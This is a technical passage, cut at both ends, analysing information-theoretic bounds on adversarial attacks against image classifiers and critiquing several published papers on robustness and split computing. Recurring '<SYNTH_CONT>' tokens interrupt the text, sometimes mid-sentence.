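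Dai and colleagues minimised the error rate instead of the log loss, but the constraints are the same for both. If the lowest error rate is zero, every q_v can equal 1, so the lowest log loss is zero too. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, they found a lowest error rate of zero at ℓ2 budgets of 1.0 and 2.0. Because 2.0 is larger than both 0.5 and 1.74, no attack within either standard budget can remove any information about the labels of the training images, and when such an attack fools a network on those images, the cause is entirely misreading.

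Trained networks are far from this optimum. Dai and colleagues looked up the best models on a leaderboard for certified robustness, where an answer counts as correct only if there is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes it.

| Data set | ℓ2 budget | Lowest possible error on training images | Error of the best certified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0% | 27% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0% | 44% |
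| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0% | 80% |

These models date from 2023 or earlier, and certification can count an answer as wrong when no attack would change it. But networks also have high error when neither limitation applies. In a three-class test with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images per class, TRADES couldn't get the error much below 60% (guessing would give 67%), although the optimal error at that perturbation budget was close to zero. This is the error on the training images, so poor generalisation to new images doesn't explain it.

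### Larger groups of images

Finding every group of images that the attacker could merge is too slow for ten classes. Leaving out the larger groups removes constraints, which cannot raise the calculated optimum, so the result is still a lower bound. At a budget of 3 on CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues found about 3 million groups of three images and 10 million groups of four, and including them didn't change the bound.

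García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, and here the attacker tries to move the distributions of different classes onto each other. In tests on 100 images per class from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, bounds based on pairs alone were nearly identical to bounds that included groups of three, as long as the lowest possible error was under 30%.

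### Why a training set gives too low a bound

A decoder that copies the label of the nearest training image achieves zero loss on CIFAR-10 training images. An attacked image is within ε of its original, and every training image from another class is more than 2ε from that original, so the training image nearest the attacked one always has the correct label. But this decoder stores the training images, and the same method does poorly on new photographs.

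The best classifier for a sample is chosen to fit that sample, so the classifier that is best for the whole population can't achieve a lower loss on that sample. Averaged over possible samples, the calculated bound is therefore no higher than the population's true minimum loss. The bound rose as Bhagoji and colleagues used more training images, because a larger sample contains more pairs that the attacker can merge.

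They also tested the bound on synthetic data from two Gaussian distributions, where they could calculate the population loss exactly. For these distributions, the strongest attack shifts the two classes towards each other, and the best robust loss is the ordinary loss for the shifted classes. In two dimensions, the sample bound was close to the population loss. In 100 dimensions, it was much too low at small budgets, because points in a high-dimensional space are far apart even when their distributions overlap. Photographs have thousands of dimensions, so a bound of zero is weak evidence that an attacker can't remove information from photographs in general.

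The cat-and-horse classifiers show that a zero bound can imply little about new images. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, adversarial training and TRADES both reduced the robust training loss to zero. On test images, the robust loss was about 1 nat, worse than always predicting 50–50, and accuracy under attack was just above 50%. At a budget of 2.0, accuracy under attack was below 50%. The test results don't show whether the attack removed the label information from those images or the networks failed to use it correctly.

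## What does a loss of information imply for the error rate?

H(Y|T′) equals the lowest log loss that any decoder can reach from the attacked representation T′. It does not determine the error rate, because the same number of bits can occur with very different error rates, but two inequalities limit the range. Fano's inequality uses the remaining uncertainty to give a lower bound on every decoder's error rate, and Pinsker's inequality uses the residual information to give an upper bound on the best decoder's extra errors.

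### The lowest possible error rate

Suppose a decoder uses T′ to guess one of K labels and is wrong with probability e. Fano's inequality is

H(Y|T′) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1)

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e.

The proof, which *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) also uses, introduces a variable that records whether the guess is wrong. For someone who knows the guess, this variable supplies at most h(e) bits on average. If the guess is right, they then know the label. If it is wrong, which happens with probability e, K − 1 labels remain, and choosing among them takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits. The right-hand side is therefore at least the uncertainty about the label given the guess. That uncertainty is at least H(Y|T′), because the decoder computes its guess from T′ and can't add label information.

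Since h(e) never exceeds 1 bit, a simpler but weaker version is

e ≥ [H(Y|T′) − 1] / log₂ K

With 1,000 equally likely classes and H(Y|T′) = 5 bits, the simplified form of Fano's inequality gives a minimum error rate of (5 − 1)/log₂ 1,000 = 4/9.97, or about 40%. The exact form gives 40.4%. This bound applies to every decoder, including the frozen one and any network that a defender later trains on attacked data.

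For equally likely labels, *Learning CNF formulas from uniform random solutions in the local lemma regime* (2025) states the weaker version in terms of mutual information. In bits, it is e ≥ 1 − [I(T′;Y) + 1] / log₂ K. With two labels, this form never gives a minimum error above zero, but the exact inequality can. In the one-bit example, flipping 20% of the bits at random raises H(Y|T′) to 0.827 bits. The exact inequality then gives a minimum error of 26%, which is the best decoder's actual error rate.

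### The same information with more errors

Fano's minimum can be far below the true error rate. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) derives two conditions for equality when the labels are equally likely. The error rate must be the same whichever label the decoder guesses, and when the guess is wrong, all the other labels must be equally likely. An attack that makes a robin look like one of a few similar birds breaks the second condition, because the decoder can still rule out labels such as truck and teapot.

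Suppose an attack on a 1,000-class problem always leaves 32 equally likely candidates. H(Y|T′) is again 5 bits, but the best decoder is now wrong 31 times out of 32, or 97% of the time.

No representation with 5 bits of uncertainty can force a higher error rate on the best decoder. For a given t, entropy is the average of −log₂ p(y|t) over the labels, and the most likely label has the smallest value of −log₂ p(y|t). Its probability is therefore at least 2 to the power of minus the entropy. Averaging over t preserves the inequality because this function is convex, so

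error of the best decoder ≤ 1 − 2^(−H(Y|T′))

If an attack leaves 5 bits of uncertainty among 1,000 classes, the best decoder's error rate is between 40% and 97%.

### The most errors that an attack can add

Some of those errors may have nothing to do with the attack, since the clean input may already leave the label uncertain. For the extra errors, the relevant quantity is the residual information. If R is I(X;Y|T′) in nats, then

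best error from T′ − best error from X ≤ √(R/2)

*On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues, 2020) proves this for representations that are a fixed function of the input. *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder, 2025) also allows random representations, so it covers attackers who randomise.

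To prove the bound, let a be the most likely label given the input x, and b the most likely label given the representation t. The loss of accuracy is the average of p(a|x) − p(b|t). Given t, label b is at least as likely as label a, so this difference is at most p(a|x) − p(a|t). Pinsker's inequality says that if the KL divergence between two distributions is D nats, the probabilities they give any event differ by at most √(D/2). Here D is the information distortion d(x,t). The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, and the average distortion is R, so averaging over all pairs (x,t) shows that the loss of accuracy is at most √(R/2).

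In the one-bit example with 20% random flips, R is 0.358 bits, or 0.248 nats. The best decoder's error can therefore rise by at most 35 percentage points, and it rises by 16, from 10% to 26%.

The limit also holds if the attacker uses the label, which breaks the Markov chain. The same proof works if we compare T′ with the pair (X, T′), because a decoder that sees both makes no more errors than one that sees only X.

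Because of the square root, a tiny loss of information could cause a noticeable number of errors. A residual of 0.01 bits allows up to 5.9 extra errors per hundred inputs. Rimanic and colleagues show that the error rate can come close to this limit in some cases. Suppose two inputs are equally likely, and the probability of "robin" is 0.45 for one and 0.55 for the other. A representation that merges them raises the lowest possible error rate from 45% to 50% but loses only 0.0072 bits.

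A representation can also lose information without causing any extra errors. Suppose two equally likely inputs have probabilities 0.6 and 0.9 of being "robin". Merging them gives a probability of 0.75 and loses 0.09 bits. The best decoder always answers "robin" and is wrong 25% of the time, both before and after the merge. We therefore can't derive a minimum number of extra errors from residual information alone.

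A loss of information can bound the error rate if the clean input determines the label, which is roughly true of most photographs. The lowest possible error on clean inputs is then zero, and the residual information equals H(Y|T′), so Fano's inequality and the 1 − 2^(−H) limit apply to it. The table gives the results for ten equally common classes.

| Residual information | Minimum error (Fano) | Maximum for the best decoder, 1 − 2^(−H) | Maximum from Pinsker |
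|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | 0.9% | 6.7% | 18.6% |
| 1 bit | 13.5% | 50% | 58.9% |
| 2 bits | 33.9% | 75% | 83.3% |
| 3.32 bits | 90% | 90% | over 100% |

For small losses with unambiguous inputs, Pinsker's limit is much too pessimistic. Its advantage is that it works for ambiguous inputs as well.

### No guarantee for a frozen decoder

Both maximums apply only to the best decoder for the attacked data, so zero residual information is no guarantee for a frozen decoder. The frozen decoder was wrong 90% of the time when the attacker flipped every bit.

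A limit on the frozen decoder's error rate has to account for misreading. If misreading adds M nats to the decoder's log loss, its error rate exceeds the best decoder's by at most √(2M). This follows from applying Pinsker's inequality twice, once to the label the frozen decoder predicts and once to the label that is actually most likely. When the attacker flips every bit, M is 1.76 nats and the limit is 188 percentage points, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

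### Representation vulnerability

Fano's inequality needs H(Y|T′), which depends on the labels. But developers often train a representation before they know what task it will serve. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, therefore measure how much information about the input, rather than the label, an attacker can remove. For a representation T = g(X), they define the representation vulnerability as

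RV_ε(g) = sup [I(X;g(X)) − I(X′;g(X′))]

The supremum is over every distribution of X′ that an attacker can produce by moving each input by at most ε. (In optimal transport, this set of distributions is called an ∞-Wasserstein ball.) The supremum is never negative, because the attacker can leave every input unchanged.

Their theorem concerns adversarial risk, which is 1 minus robust accuracy. If the K labels are equally common, then for every classifier built on g,

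adversarial risk ≥ 1 − [I(X;T) − RV_ε(g) + log 2] / log K

The difference I(X;T) − RV_ε(g) is the least information about the input that an attacker can leave in the representation. A high vulnerability doesn't guarantee a strong bound if the representation started with a lot of information.

The proof has three steps:

1. Adversarial risk is at least the error rate under any allowed shift of the inputs, since an attacker could choose that shift.
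2. For a shift made without using the label, Y → X → X′ → T′ → guess is a Markov chain. Fano's inequality gives an error of at least 1 − [I(Y;guess) + log 2] / log K, and by the data-processing inequality I(Y;guess) can't exceed I(X′;T′).
3. Choosing the shift with the smallest I(X′;T′) gives the strongest bound, which no longer depends on the classifier.

### When the theorem says nothing

The bound is above zero only if the attacker can reduce I(X′;T′) below log K − log 2, which is 2.32 bits for ten classes. But I(X′;T′) counts everything the representation reveals about the input, including the background, the lighting and the exact pose, so it can be far larger than any amount of label information.

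For example, take the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 as the whole population, and suppose a representation still distinguishes all of them after any allowed attack. Then I(X′;T′) is at least 15.6 bits, and the theorem's lower bound on the adversarial risk is only −400%. The bound would be the same even if the classifier on top were wrong every time.

With two labels (K = 2), the lower bound on the error rate reduces to −I(X′;T′)/log 2. This is never above zero, so the theorem doesn't constrain the error rate in a two-class problem.

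The bound is weak because the second step of the proof replaces label information with input information. Using I(T′;Y) would give a stronger bound, but computing it requires labels. For the same reason, a high vulnerability doesn't necessarily mean that a classifier will fail. If a representation records both the bird and the background, an attack that scrambles only the background lowers I(X′;T′) but causes no errors.

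Zhu and colleagues do prove a close connection in one simple case. The inputs come from two Gaussian distributions, one for each class, and the representation is a single bit showing which side of a plane the input is on. If G is the rise in error under attack for the best non-constant classifier, their argument gives, in bits,

1 − h(½ − G/2) ≤ RV_ε(g) ≤ 1 − h(½ − G)

The published theorem swaps these two limits, apparently because its proof is missing a factor of ½. A rise in error of 30 percentage points corresponds to a vulnerability between 0.07 and 0.28 bits. This result gives a useful bound where the general theorem does not, but it depends on the one-bit representation.

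### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Zhu and colleagues tested the general theorem on several image networks. The representation was each network's final scores before they become probabilities, and the budget was 8/255 in ℓ∞. To estimate mutual information, they trained a second network to distinguish true pairs of image and representation from mismatched pairs. They searched for the worst shift by changing the images to lower that estimate.

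Networks with lower estimated vulnerability generally lost less accuracy under attack. For ordinary networks, the estimated worst-case information and the accuracy under attack were both close to zero, while the theorem's upper bound on accuracy was about 30%. That 30% is log 2/log 10, the slack in the short form of Fano's inequality. The exact form would have given a bound of 10%, the accuracy of guessing.

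Adversarially trained networks reached about 50% accuracy under attack, while the theorem's upper limit was about 75%. The best of them, a DenseNet121, had an estimated 1.08 nats of worst-case information, which limits accuracy to 77.0%. The exact form of Fano's inequality would lower this limit to about 71.5%. The paper calls the bound "reasonably tight".

The reported limits on accuracy may be too low, for two reasons. First, the estimates of information on clean images were at most 1.25 nats for ordinary networks, but a small ordinary network in the same paper was 86.3% accurate, which by Fano's inequality requires at least 1.60 nats. If the worst-case estimates are also too low, the true limits are higher. Second, the final measurement attacks test images against an estimator with fixed weights, so the attack may have fooled the estimator, just as it fools a frozen decoder, without removing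 the information.

The researchers also used worst-case information as a training goal. They trained an encoder on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images to keep as much information as possible after the worst shift, then used labels to train a small classifier on its output. They compared this encoder with one trained by an earlier method that maximises ordinary mutual information.

| Encoder | Classifier on top | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
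|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary information | Ordinary training | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary information | Adversarial training | 29.8% | 15.1% |
| Worst-case information | Ordinary training | 62.5% | 14.1% |
| Worst-case information | Adversarial training | 52.3% | 31.5% |
| Trained with labels and attacks | (trained together) | 70.7% | 40.5% |

The encoder matters, since adversarial training of the classifier alone did little for the ordinary encoder and halved its clean accuracy. The theorem doesn't explain that failure, because it allows 30% accuracy even when no information is left. The attack used only seven gradient steps, so a stronger one would probably lower all the accuracies in the last column.

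### Robust representations that hide a private attribute

Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory*, extended the method to representations that must also hide a private attribute, such as a person's gender. They measure mutual information and vulnerability conditional on that attribute, which they call u, and state the following bound for two-class tasks:

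adversarial risk ≥ [RV_ε(g|u) − I(X;T|u)] / log 2

Like the original two-label theorem, this bound is never above zero and places no restriction on any classifier, although the paper describes it as linking lower vulnerability to better robustness.

Their privacy guarantee does set a minimum error rate. For a private attribute u with two values, they show that anyone guessing u from T is wrong with probability at least H(u|T) / [2 log₂(6/H(u|T))]. When H(u|T) is 0.827 bits, this lower bound is 14.5%, while the exact form of Fano's inequality gives 26%.

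The method had some success in experiments. On CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, the task was to detect gray hair while hiding gender, with attacks limited to an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. Without the privacy goal, accuracy was 91% on clean images and 87% under attack, but another classifier inferred gender correctly from the representation 81% of the time. With the strongest privacy setting, the accuracy of gender inference fell to 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy on the hair task fell to 81% on clean images and 71% under attack.

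Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if the label is more common in one group than in the other. Suppose 20% of the men and 5% of the women in a dataset have gray hair. A classifier whose representation reveals nothing about gender must predict gray hair equally often in both groups, so the groups' error rates add up to at least 15 percentage points. The paper states this kind of result for the overall error rate, but its proof supports it only for that sum.

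## At equal residual information, is an attack on a hidden layer less harmful?

Residual information is measured in bits about the label wherever in a network an attack takes place, so it should let us compare an attack on the input with an attack on a hidden layer. Zhang and colleagues compared the two for networks split between a phone and a server, and concluded that the hidden-layer attack does less harm at equal distortion. In the version published in *Computer Networks* in 2025, they add that a later split makes the representation more robust but requires the phone to do more of the computing. No one seems to have published a reply to the theorem.

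### The argument

Let X′ be the attacked input and T_in the representation that the network computes from it. Let T_hid be the representation that results when the attacker leaves the input alone and alters the hidden layer. The proof then takes five steps:

1. For the input attack, the paper defines the distortion as I(X′;Y|T_in), which equals I(X′;Y) − I(T_in;Y).
2. For the hidden-layer attack, it defines the distortion as I(X;Y|T_hid), which equals I(X;Y) − I(T_hid;Y).
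3. If the two distortions are equal, then I(X′;Y) − I(T_in;Y) = I(X;Y) − I(T_hid;Y).
4. The attacker computes X′ from X, so by the data-processing inequality I(X′;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).
5. Therefore I(T_in;Y) ≤ I(T_hid;Y), and the hidden-layer attack leaves at least as much label information.

The algebra is correct, but the two distortions are measured from different inputs. The distortion for the hidden-layer attack is measured from the clean input, so it includes everything lost on the way to T_hid. The distortion for the input attack is measured from the attacked input, so it includes only what the network loses afterwards and omits I(X;Y|X′), the label information that the attacker removed from the input.

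Rearranging step 3 shows that this omission is the whole of the supposed advantage:

I(T_hid;Y) − I(T_in;Y) = I(X;Y) − I(X′;Y) = I(X;Y|X′)

Suppose the network's first layer in the one-bit example passes the bit on unchanged. An attacker who flips 20% of the input bits at random removes 0.358 bits of label information. But T_in is identical to X′, so this attack has zero distortion by the paper's definition. A hidden-layer attack with zero distortion removes no label information, so the theorem is correct that it is less harmful than the input attack. But if the attacker flips 20% of the bits after the layer instead of before it, the decoder receives exactly the same thing.

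Measuring both attacks from the clean input removes the discrepancy. The residual information is then I(X;Y) − I(T_in;Y) for the input attack and I(X;Y) − I(T_hid;Y) for the hidden-layer attack. If these are equal, so are I(T_in;Y) and I(T_hid;Y), and neither attack has an advantage. The proof of the depth result uses the same argument, with two successive layers replacing the input and the hidden layer, so it has the same flaw.

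### Counting only what the attacker removes

We could instead count only what each attacker removes at the point of attack. That is I(X;Y|X′) for the input attack and I(T;Y|T_hid) for the hidden-layer attack, where T is the clean representation. If these two amounts are equal, then

I(T_hid;Y) − I(T_in;Y) = I(X′;Y|T_in) − I(X;Y|T)

The right-hand side is the label information the network itself loses from attacked inputs, minus what it loses from clean ones. The hidden-layer attack is less harmful only if the network loses more from attacked inputs than from clean ones.

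An attack on a hidden layer can be more or less harmful. When the one-bit example includes a noisy layer that flips 5% of the bits, that layer loses 0.115 bits of information from clean inputs but only 0.034 from attacked ones. Removing 0.358 bits before the layer therefore leaves 0.139 bits after it, while removing 0.358 bits after the layer leaves only 0.058, so the hidden-layer attack does more harm here. The reverse can happen with pictures like those that Ilyas and colleagues altered to imitate an unrelated picture in the last hidden layer, because the picture keeps its label information while the network loses it.

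Zhang and colleagues explain their depth result by saying that successive layers amplify a small loss of information. That happens in this last case, but the noisy layer reduces the loss, and we can't tell from the data-processing inequality which to expect from a trained network.

### Equal information, different errors

At equal residual information, an attack on a hidden layer can be far more harmful than an attack on the input. Flipping every bit in the pass-through layer and leaving the input alone both give a residual of zero, but the frozen decoder is wrong 90% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second. Even a correct theorem about I(T;Y) would therefore not predict attack success rates, which depend on the decoder. Zhang and colleagues argue that I(T;Y) measures robustness because it is an upper bound on the label information in the network's answer, but the network can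 do much worse than that bound.

A second paper from the same group, *Resilience of Entropy Model in Distributed Neural Networks* (Zhang, Abdi and colleagues, 2024), assumes that the attacked input has the same true label probabilities as the clean one, and that only the classifier's approximation of them goes wrong. If this assumption of pure misreading is right, I(X;Y|X′) is zero and the theorem gives the hidden layer no advantage, even with its original definitions. The assumption is reasonable for small perturbations of photographs. The conflict-graph calculations showed that attacks within the standard CIFAR-10 budgets can't remove any label information from the training images.

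### The claim about compression

The other main theorem in the split-computing paper concerns the size of the representation:

I(T_adv;Y) = I*(T;Y) − O(|T||Y|/√n)

Here T_adv is the attacked representation, and I*(T;Y) is the label information that an ideal version of the network would keep. The representation can take |T| values and the label |Y| values, and n is the number of examples. According to the theorem, compressing the representation shrinks |T| and so reduces the effect of an attack, but too much compression lowers I*(T;Y).

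The last term comes from an earlier result that an estimate of mutual information from n random examples differs from the true value by at most an amount of this order. Zhang and colleagues reason that attackers want to reduce performance, so an attack pushes the information down to the bottom of this range.

That doesn't follow, because the range describes random variation in sampling from one fixed distribution, and an attacker changes the distribution. Similarly, a poll's margin of error describes how far the poll may be from current opinion, not how many votes an advertising campaign could change. The earlier result is also only an upper bound, so the error may be much smaller.

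The formula also doesn't contain the budget ε, so it predicts the same loss for a tiny perturbation as for a huge one. The predicted loss shrinks to zero as n grows, which would mean that no attack can remove information from a network with enough data. But in the one-bit example, where we know the distribution exactly, as if n were infinite, random flips still remove 0.358 bits. At realistic values of n, the term is too large to be useful, since a layer of only 100 on-off units has more than 10³⁰ possible values.

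### A test on handwritten digits

The paper includes one experiment that estimates label information. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST to 99.42% accuracy. They attacked either its input or the output of its second layer with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard iterative attack. In both places, they limited the change to any single value to the same ε, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.10.

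The hidden-layer attack did less harm at every budget. At ε = 0.05, accuracy was 78.6% after the input attack and 88.6% after the hidden-layer attack. At ε = 0.10, it was 1.2% and 20.6%, respectively. Five estimators of I(T;Y) also gave values at least as high for the hidden-layer attack as for the input attack, and the paper presents this as support for its theorem.

However, the theorem is about attacks with equal distortion, whereas these attacks had equal ε. Since I(X;Y) is the same for both, a higher I(T;Y) means lower residual information, so the estimates imply that the distortions were unequal. A better test is to pair an input attack with a hidden-layer attack that leaves about the same estimated I(T;Y) and compare the accuracies. The published figures allow this, because the hidden-layer attack needs a larger ε to reach the same estimate.

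| Estimator | Estimated I(T;Y), input attack | Estimated I(T;Y), hidden attack | Accuracy, input attack | Accuracy, hidden attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINE | 1.62 (ε = 0.07) | 1.62 (ε = 0.10) | 31.6% | 20.6% |
| NWJ | 1.01 (ε = 0.05) | 1.00 (ε = 0.09) | 78.6% | 34.8% |
| CPC | 1.83 (ε = 0.08) | 1.81 (ε = 0.10) | 13.5% | 20.6% |
| CLUB | 8.81 (ε = 0.09) | 8.77 (ε = 0.10) | 4.3% | 20.6% |
| DoE | 22.03 (ε = 0.05) | 22.22 (ε = 0.09) | 78.6% | 34.8% |

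The answer depends on the estimator. At equal residual information, the hidden-layer attack does more harm according to three of the estimators and less according to the other two.

Most of these estimates can't be right. With ten classes, the label carries at most 2.30 nats of information, but the CLUB and DoE estimates are several times that. At the smallest budget, the network still classified 98.7% of the attacked inputs correctly, which by Fano's inequality requires at least 2.20 nats. The MINE and NWJ estimates there were too low, at 2.01 and 1.28. Only the CPC estimate, 2.25, is in the possible range, and the comparison using CPC favours the hidden layer by 7 percentage points. This is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion, because it comes from one layer of one small network and CPC may not remain accurate when the attack is stronger.

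If CPC is roughly right, most of the damage in this experiment came from the network misreading label information that was still present. CPC estimates that 1.51 nats of label information remained after the input attack at ε = 0.10. With that much information, the best possible decoder would be right at least 45% of the time, but the network was right 1.2% of the time.

### The ImageNet experiments

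The main experiments test VGG16, ResNet50 and ResNet152 on ImageNet, each with and without a bottleneck, a narrow layer that compresses the representation before the phone sends it. Unless the paper specifies otherwise, the hidden-layer attacks alter the output of the third of each network's five blocks.

On ResNet152 with a bottleneck, at ε = 0.01, all ten attacks succeeded less often on the hidden layer than on the input. The paper gives an average difference of 57.49% and a largest difference of 88%, for the Triangle Attack, which uses only the network's answers. These are almost certainly percentage points, because elsewhere the paper describes a change in success rate from 79.5% to 75.0% as less than 5%, which is true only in percentage points. If so, the Triangle Attack succeeded on at least 88% of the inputs and at most 12% of the hidden representations. Three of the attacks, run on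 all six architectures at ε = 0.003, gave a similar average difference of 58.33.

Part of the difference comes from attacks that don't suit hidden layers. The Triangle Attack and two other black-box methods had the lowest success rates there, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to these methods searching only a lower-dimensional subset of perturbations. Such an attack can fail even when a harmful perturbation exists.

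The difference in success rate between attacks on the hidden layer and on the input also depends heavily on the bottleneck. The paper compares six compression methods at ε = 0.05. With the four that use a bottleneck, the success rate was on average 79 percentage points lower on the hidden layer than on the input for the Square Attack, and 87 points lower for the Triangle Attack. The Square Attack is a black-box method that uses the network's output scores. The other two compression methods, JPEG compression and rounding, keep the layer at its full width. With those, the differences were 55.8 points for the Square Attack and only 0.25 for the Triangle Attack, which worked about as well on the hidden layer as on the input.

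A narrower bottleneck is not always better. ResNet152 has a clean accuracy of 78.3% without a bottleneck, 77.5% with a 12-channel bottleneck and 70.0% with a 3-channel one. Adding the 12-channel bottleneck lowered the success rate of four attacks on the hidden layer, but narrowing it to 3 channels brought no further improvement and generally made the network more vulnerable. The one apparent exception was a fall in success rate from 79.5% to 75.0%, which the researchers discount as too small.

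Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence for their compression theorem, arguing that the loss of accuracy eventually outweighs the benefit of a smaller representation. But the theorem contains two unknown quantities that move in opposite directions, so it could fit almost any pattern. A simpler explanation for the initial improvement is that a narrow layer has fewer values to change, so the same ε allows a smaller total perturbation.

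The table shows the success rate of PGD at different depths, without a bottleneck.

| Network and budget | Input | First block | Third block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ε = 0.003 | 98.8% | 50.3% | 22.3% | 6.5% |
| VGG16, ε = 0.015 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 93.5% | 35.2% |
| ResNet152, ε = 0.003 | 88.1% | 65.5% | 43.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet152, ε = 0.012 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 6.0% |
| ResNet152, ε = 0.015 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 7.3% |

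Attacks succeed less often at deeper layers, but at the larger budgets most of the drop happens between the third block and the last. For ResNet152 at ε = 0.012, attacks on the input and the first block have the same success rate, despite the paper's claim that hidden representations are always more robust than the input. At ε = 0.015, attacks on the output of the third block succeed almost as often as attacks on the input.

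### What counts as an equal budget

Zhang and colleagues didn't estimate residual information for the ImageNet networks because they consider estimating it in high dimensions an open problem. Instead, they gave both attackers the same ε, which limits the mean-square change for ℓ2 attacks.

Values of ε are not directly comparable across layers, because pixel values run from 0 to 1 but hidden values have no natural scale. Suppose an engineer multiplies every value in a hidden layer by ten and divides the next layer's incoming weights by ten. The network produces the same outputs, and the residual information is unchanged because the rescaling is one-to-one. But a perturbation of 0.01 in that layer now has a tenth of its former effect. By choosing a different factor, the engineer can make the layer look as robust or as fragile as they like at a given ε.

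*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) corrects for a layer's scale with a "layer vulnerability score", which divides the change that an attack causes in the layer by the size of the layer's clean values. But this correction doesn't make residual information equal either.

### Fragile hidden layers in robust networks

Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, matched budgets differently and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They attacked the inputs of adversarially trained networks, measured how far each hidden layer's activations moved on average, and used that distance to set the budget for attacking the layer directly. Across five image data sets, attacking hidden layers reduced accuracy more than attacking the input. Accuracy generally fell as they attacked deeper layers,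 then recovered in the last few.

This way of matching favours the hidden-layer attacker. If the budget were the largest distance an input attack can move the layer, the hidden-layer attacker could reach every hidden state the input attacker can, plus many that no picture would produce, so it could never do worse. Kumari and colleagues based the budget on an average, so this isn't guaranteed in their experiments, but some of the fragility they found follows from the choice of budget.

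Their training results are harder to dismiss. They took adversarially trained networks and briefly trained them further on attacks against both a hidden layer and the input. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack on the input rose to 53.0%, compared with 46.2% after the same amount of ordinary adversarial training and 46.4% after training with random noise in the hidden layer. Clean accuracy also rose slightly, to 87.8%. Training on perturbations aimed at the hidden layer's weak directions made the networks more robust to input attacks, so input attacks must have been exploiting some of the same weaknesses. However, PGD is a weaker attack than AutoAttack and may overstate the gain.

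In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu trained an extra classifier on a hidden layer and then altered the input image to fool it. For seven published defences, perturbations that targeted an early layer often made the network's final answer wrong too, even though some of these defences had resisted ordinary PGD. Because the attack alters the input, it doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by altering the layer directly.

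Depth doesn't have a consistent effect either. *APEX* (2026) added random noise to one layer at a time in ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100, and found that noise in deeper layers made the output more uncertain. Zhang and colleagues, however, found deeper layers harder to attack. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because random noise is a poor substitute for an attack and the scale of the values may differ between layers in both experiments.

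Small budgets in hidden layers also have a more practical problem. A limit on changes to a photograph keeps the attack invisible to people, but nobody looks at the numbers a phone sends to a server. An attacker on the link could replace the whole representation with one computed from a different picture. The only limit on the attacker is whatever check the server runs on the data it receives.

Such checks can fail. *AdVAR-DNN* (Yousefi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that alters the transmitted representation, and reports a high success rate on CIFAR-100 with little or no chance of detection. In *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, Yousefi and Debroy (2026) built a detector for this kind of attack that scored up to 90%, where guessing scores 50%. It did worse when the network was split at a deeper layer, because attacked representations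 there look more like clean ones. A deeper split may therefore make an attack at a fixed ε less likely to succeed, but also let the attacker use a larger ε unnoticed.

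## Can residual information be estimated for a large network?

In the MNIST experiment on split computing, two estimators gave 1.01 and 22.03 nats of label information for the same layer under the same attack, although ten classes allow at most 2.30 nats.

The quantity to estimate is H(Y|T′), which equals residual information if the input determines the label and is an upper bound on it otherwise. An analyst normally has only a sample of attacked representations with their labels. One extra round of training is enough to show from such a sample that H(Y|T′) is small, but showing that it is large requires further assumptions.

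### Counting

The obvious method is to count how often each representation occurs with each label and treat the frequencies as probabilities. Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010), in *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck*, proved a limit on the error of this estimate. With m examples, the estimate of I(T;Y) is wrong by at most about

(3|T| + 2) ln m √ln(4/δ) / √(2m) nats

with probability 1 − δ, where |T| is the number of values that the representation can take. The number of possible inputs doesn't appear, so counting can work for a representation with few values however varied the pictures are. But the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows roughly as the square of |T|.

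In a formula from *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013), the sample size grows more slowly, in proportion to the number of possible pairs of representation and label. For a layer of 100 on-off units and ten labels, the formula still gives a sample size of more than 10³³ to bring the observed frequencies within a total distance of 0.1 of the true probabilities.

Both formulas cover the worst case and can be very pessimistic. In the one-bit example with 20% random flips, the first guarantees an error below 0.16 nats from a million examples, while the typical error from 10,000 is about 0.005 nats. But counting does fail for a wide layer. Suppose we give each of 50,000 labelled pictures a random string of 100 bits. The strings contain no information about the labels, but almost certainly no two pictures get the same string, so each string occurs with only one label. Counting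 then gives H(Y|T) = 0, so the strings appear to carry all 3.32 bits of label information.

A network has fewer possible states when each of its units can take only a few values. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) uses such low-precision networks to compute mutual information exactly for a data set, but the result is not exact for the population that the pictures come from.

### Bins and noise

Many studies of neural networks measure I(X;T), the information that a layer keeps about the whole input. In a network without internal noise, this quantity is nearly meaningless, because a continuous input has infinitely many digits and the layer usually passes on enough of them to make I(X;T) infinite. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) cites Amjad and Geiger's proof of this for many common activation functions, including tanh, sigmoid and leaky ReLU. Representation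 vulnerability is calculated from I(X;T), so the estimates of about 1 nat for CIFAR-10 networks probably reflect the estimator more than the networks.

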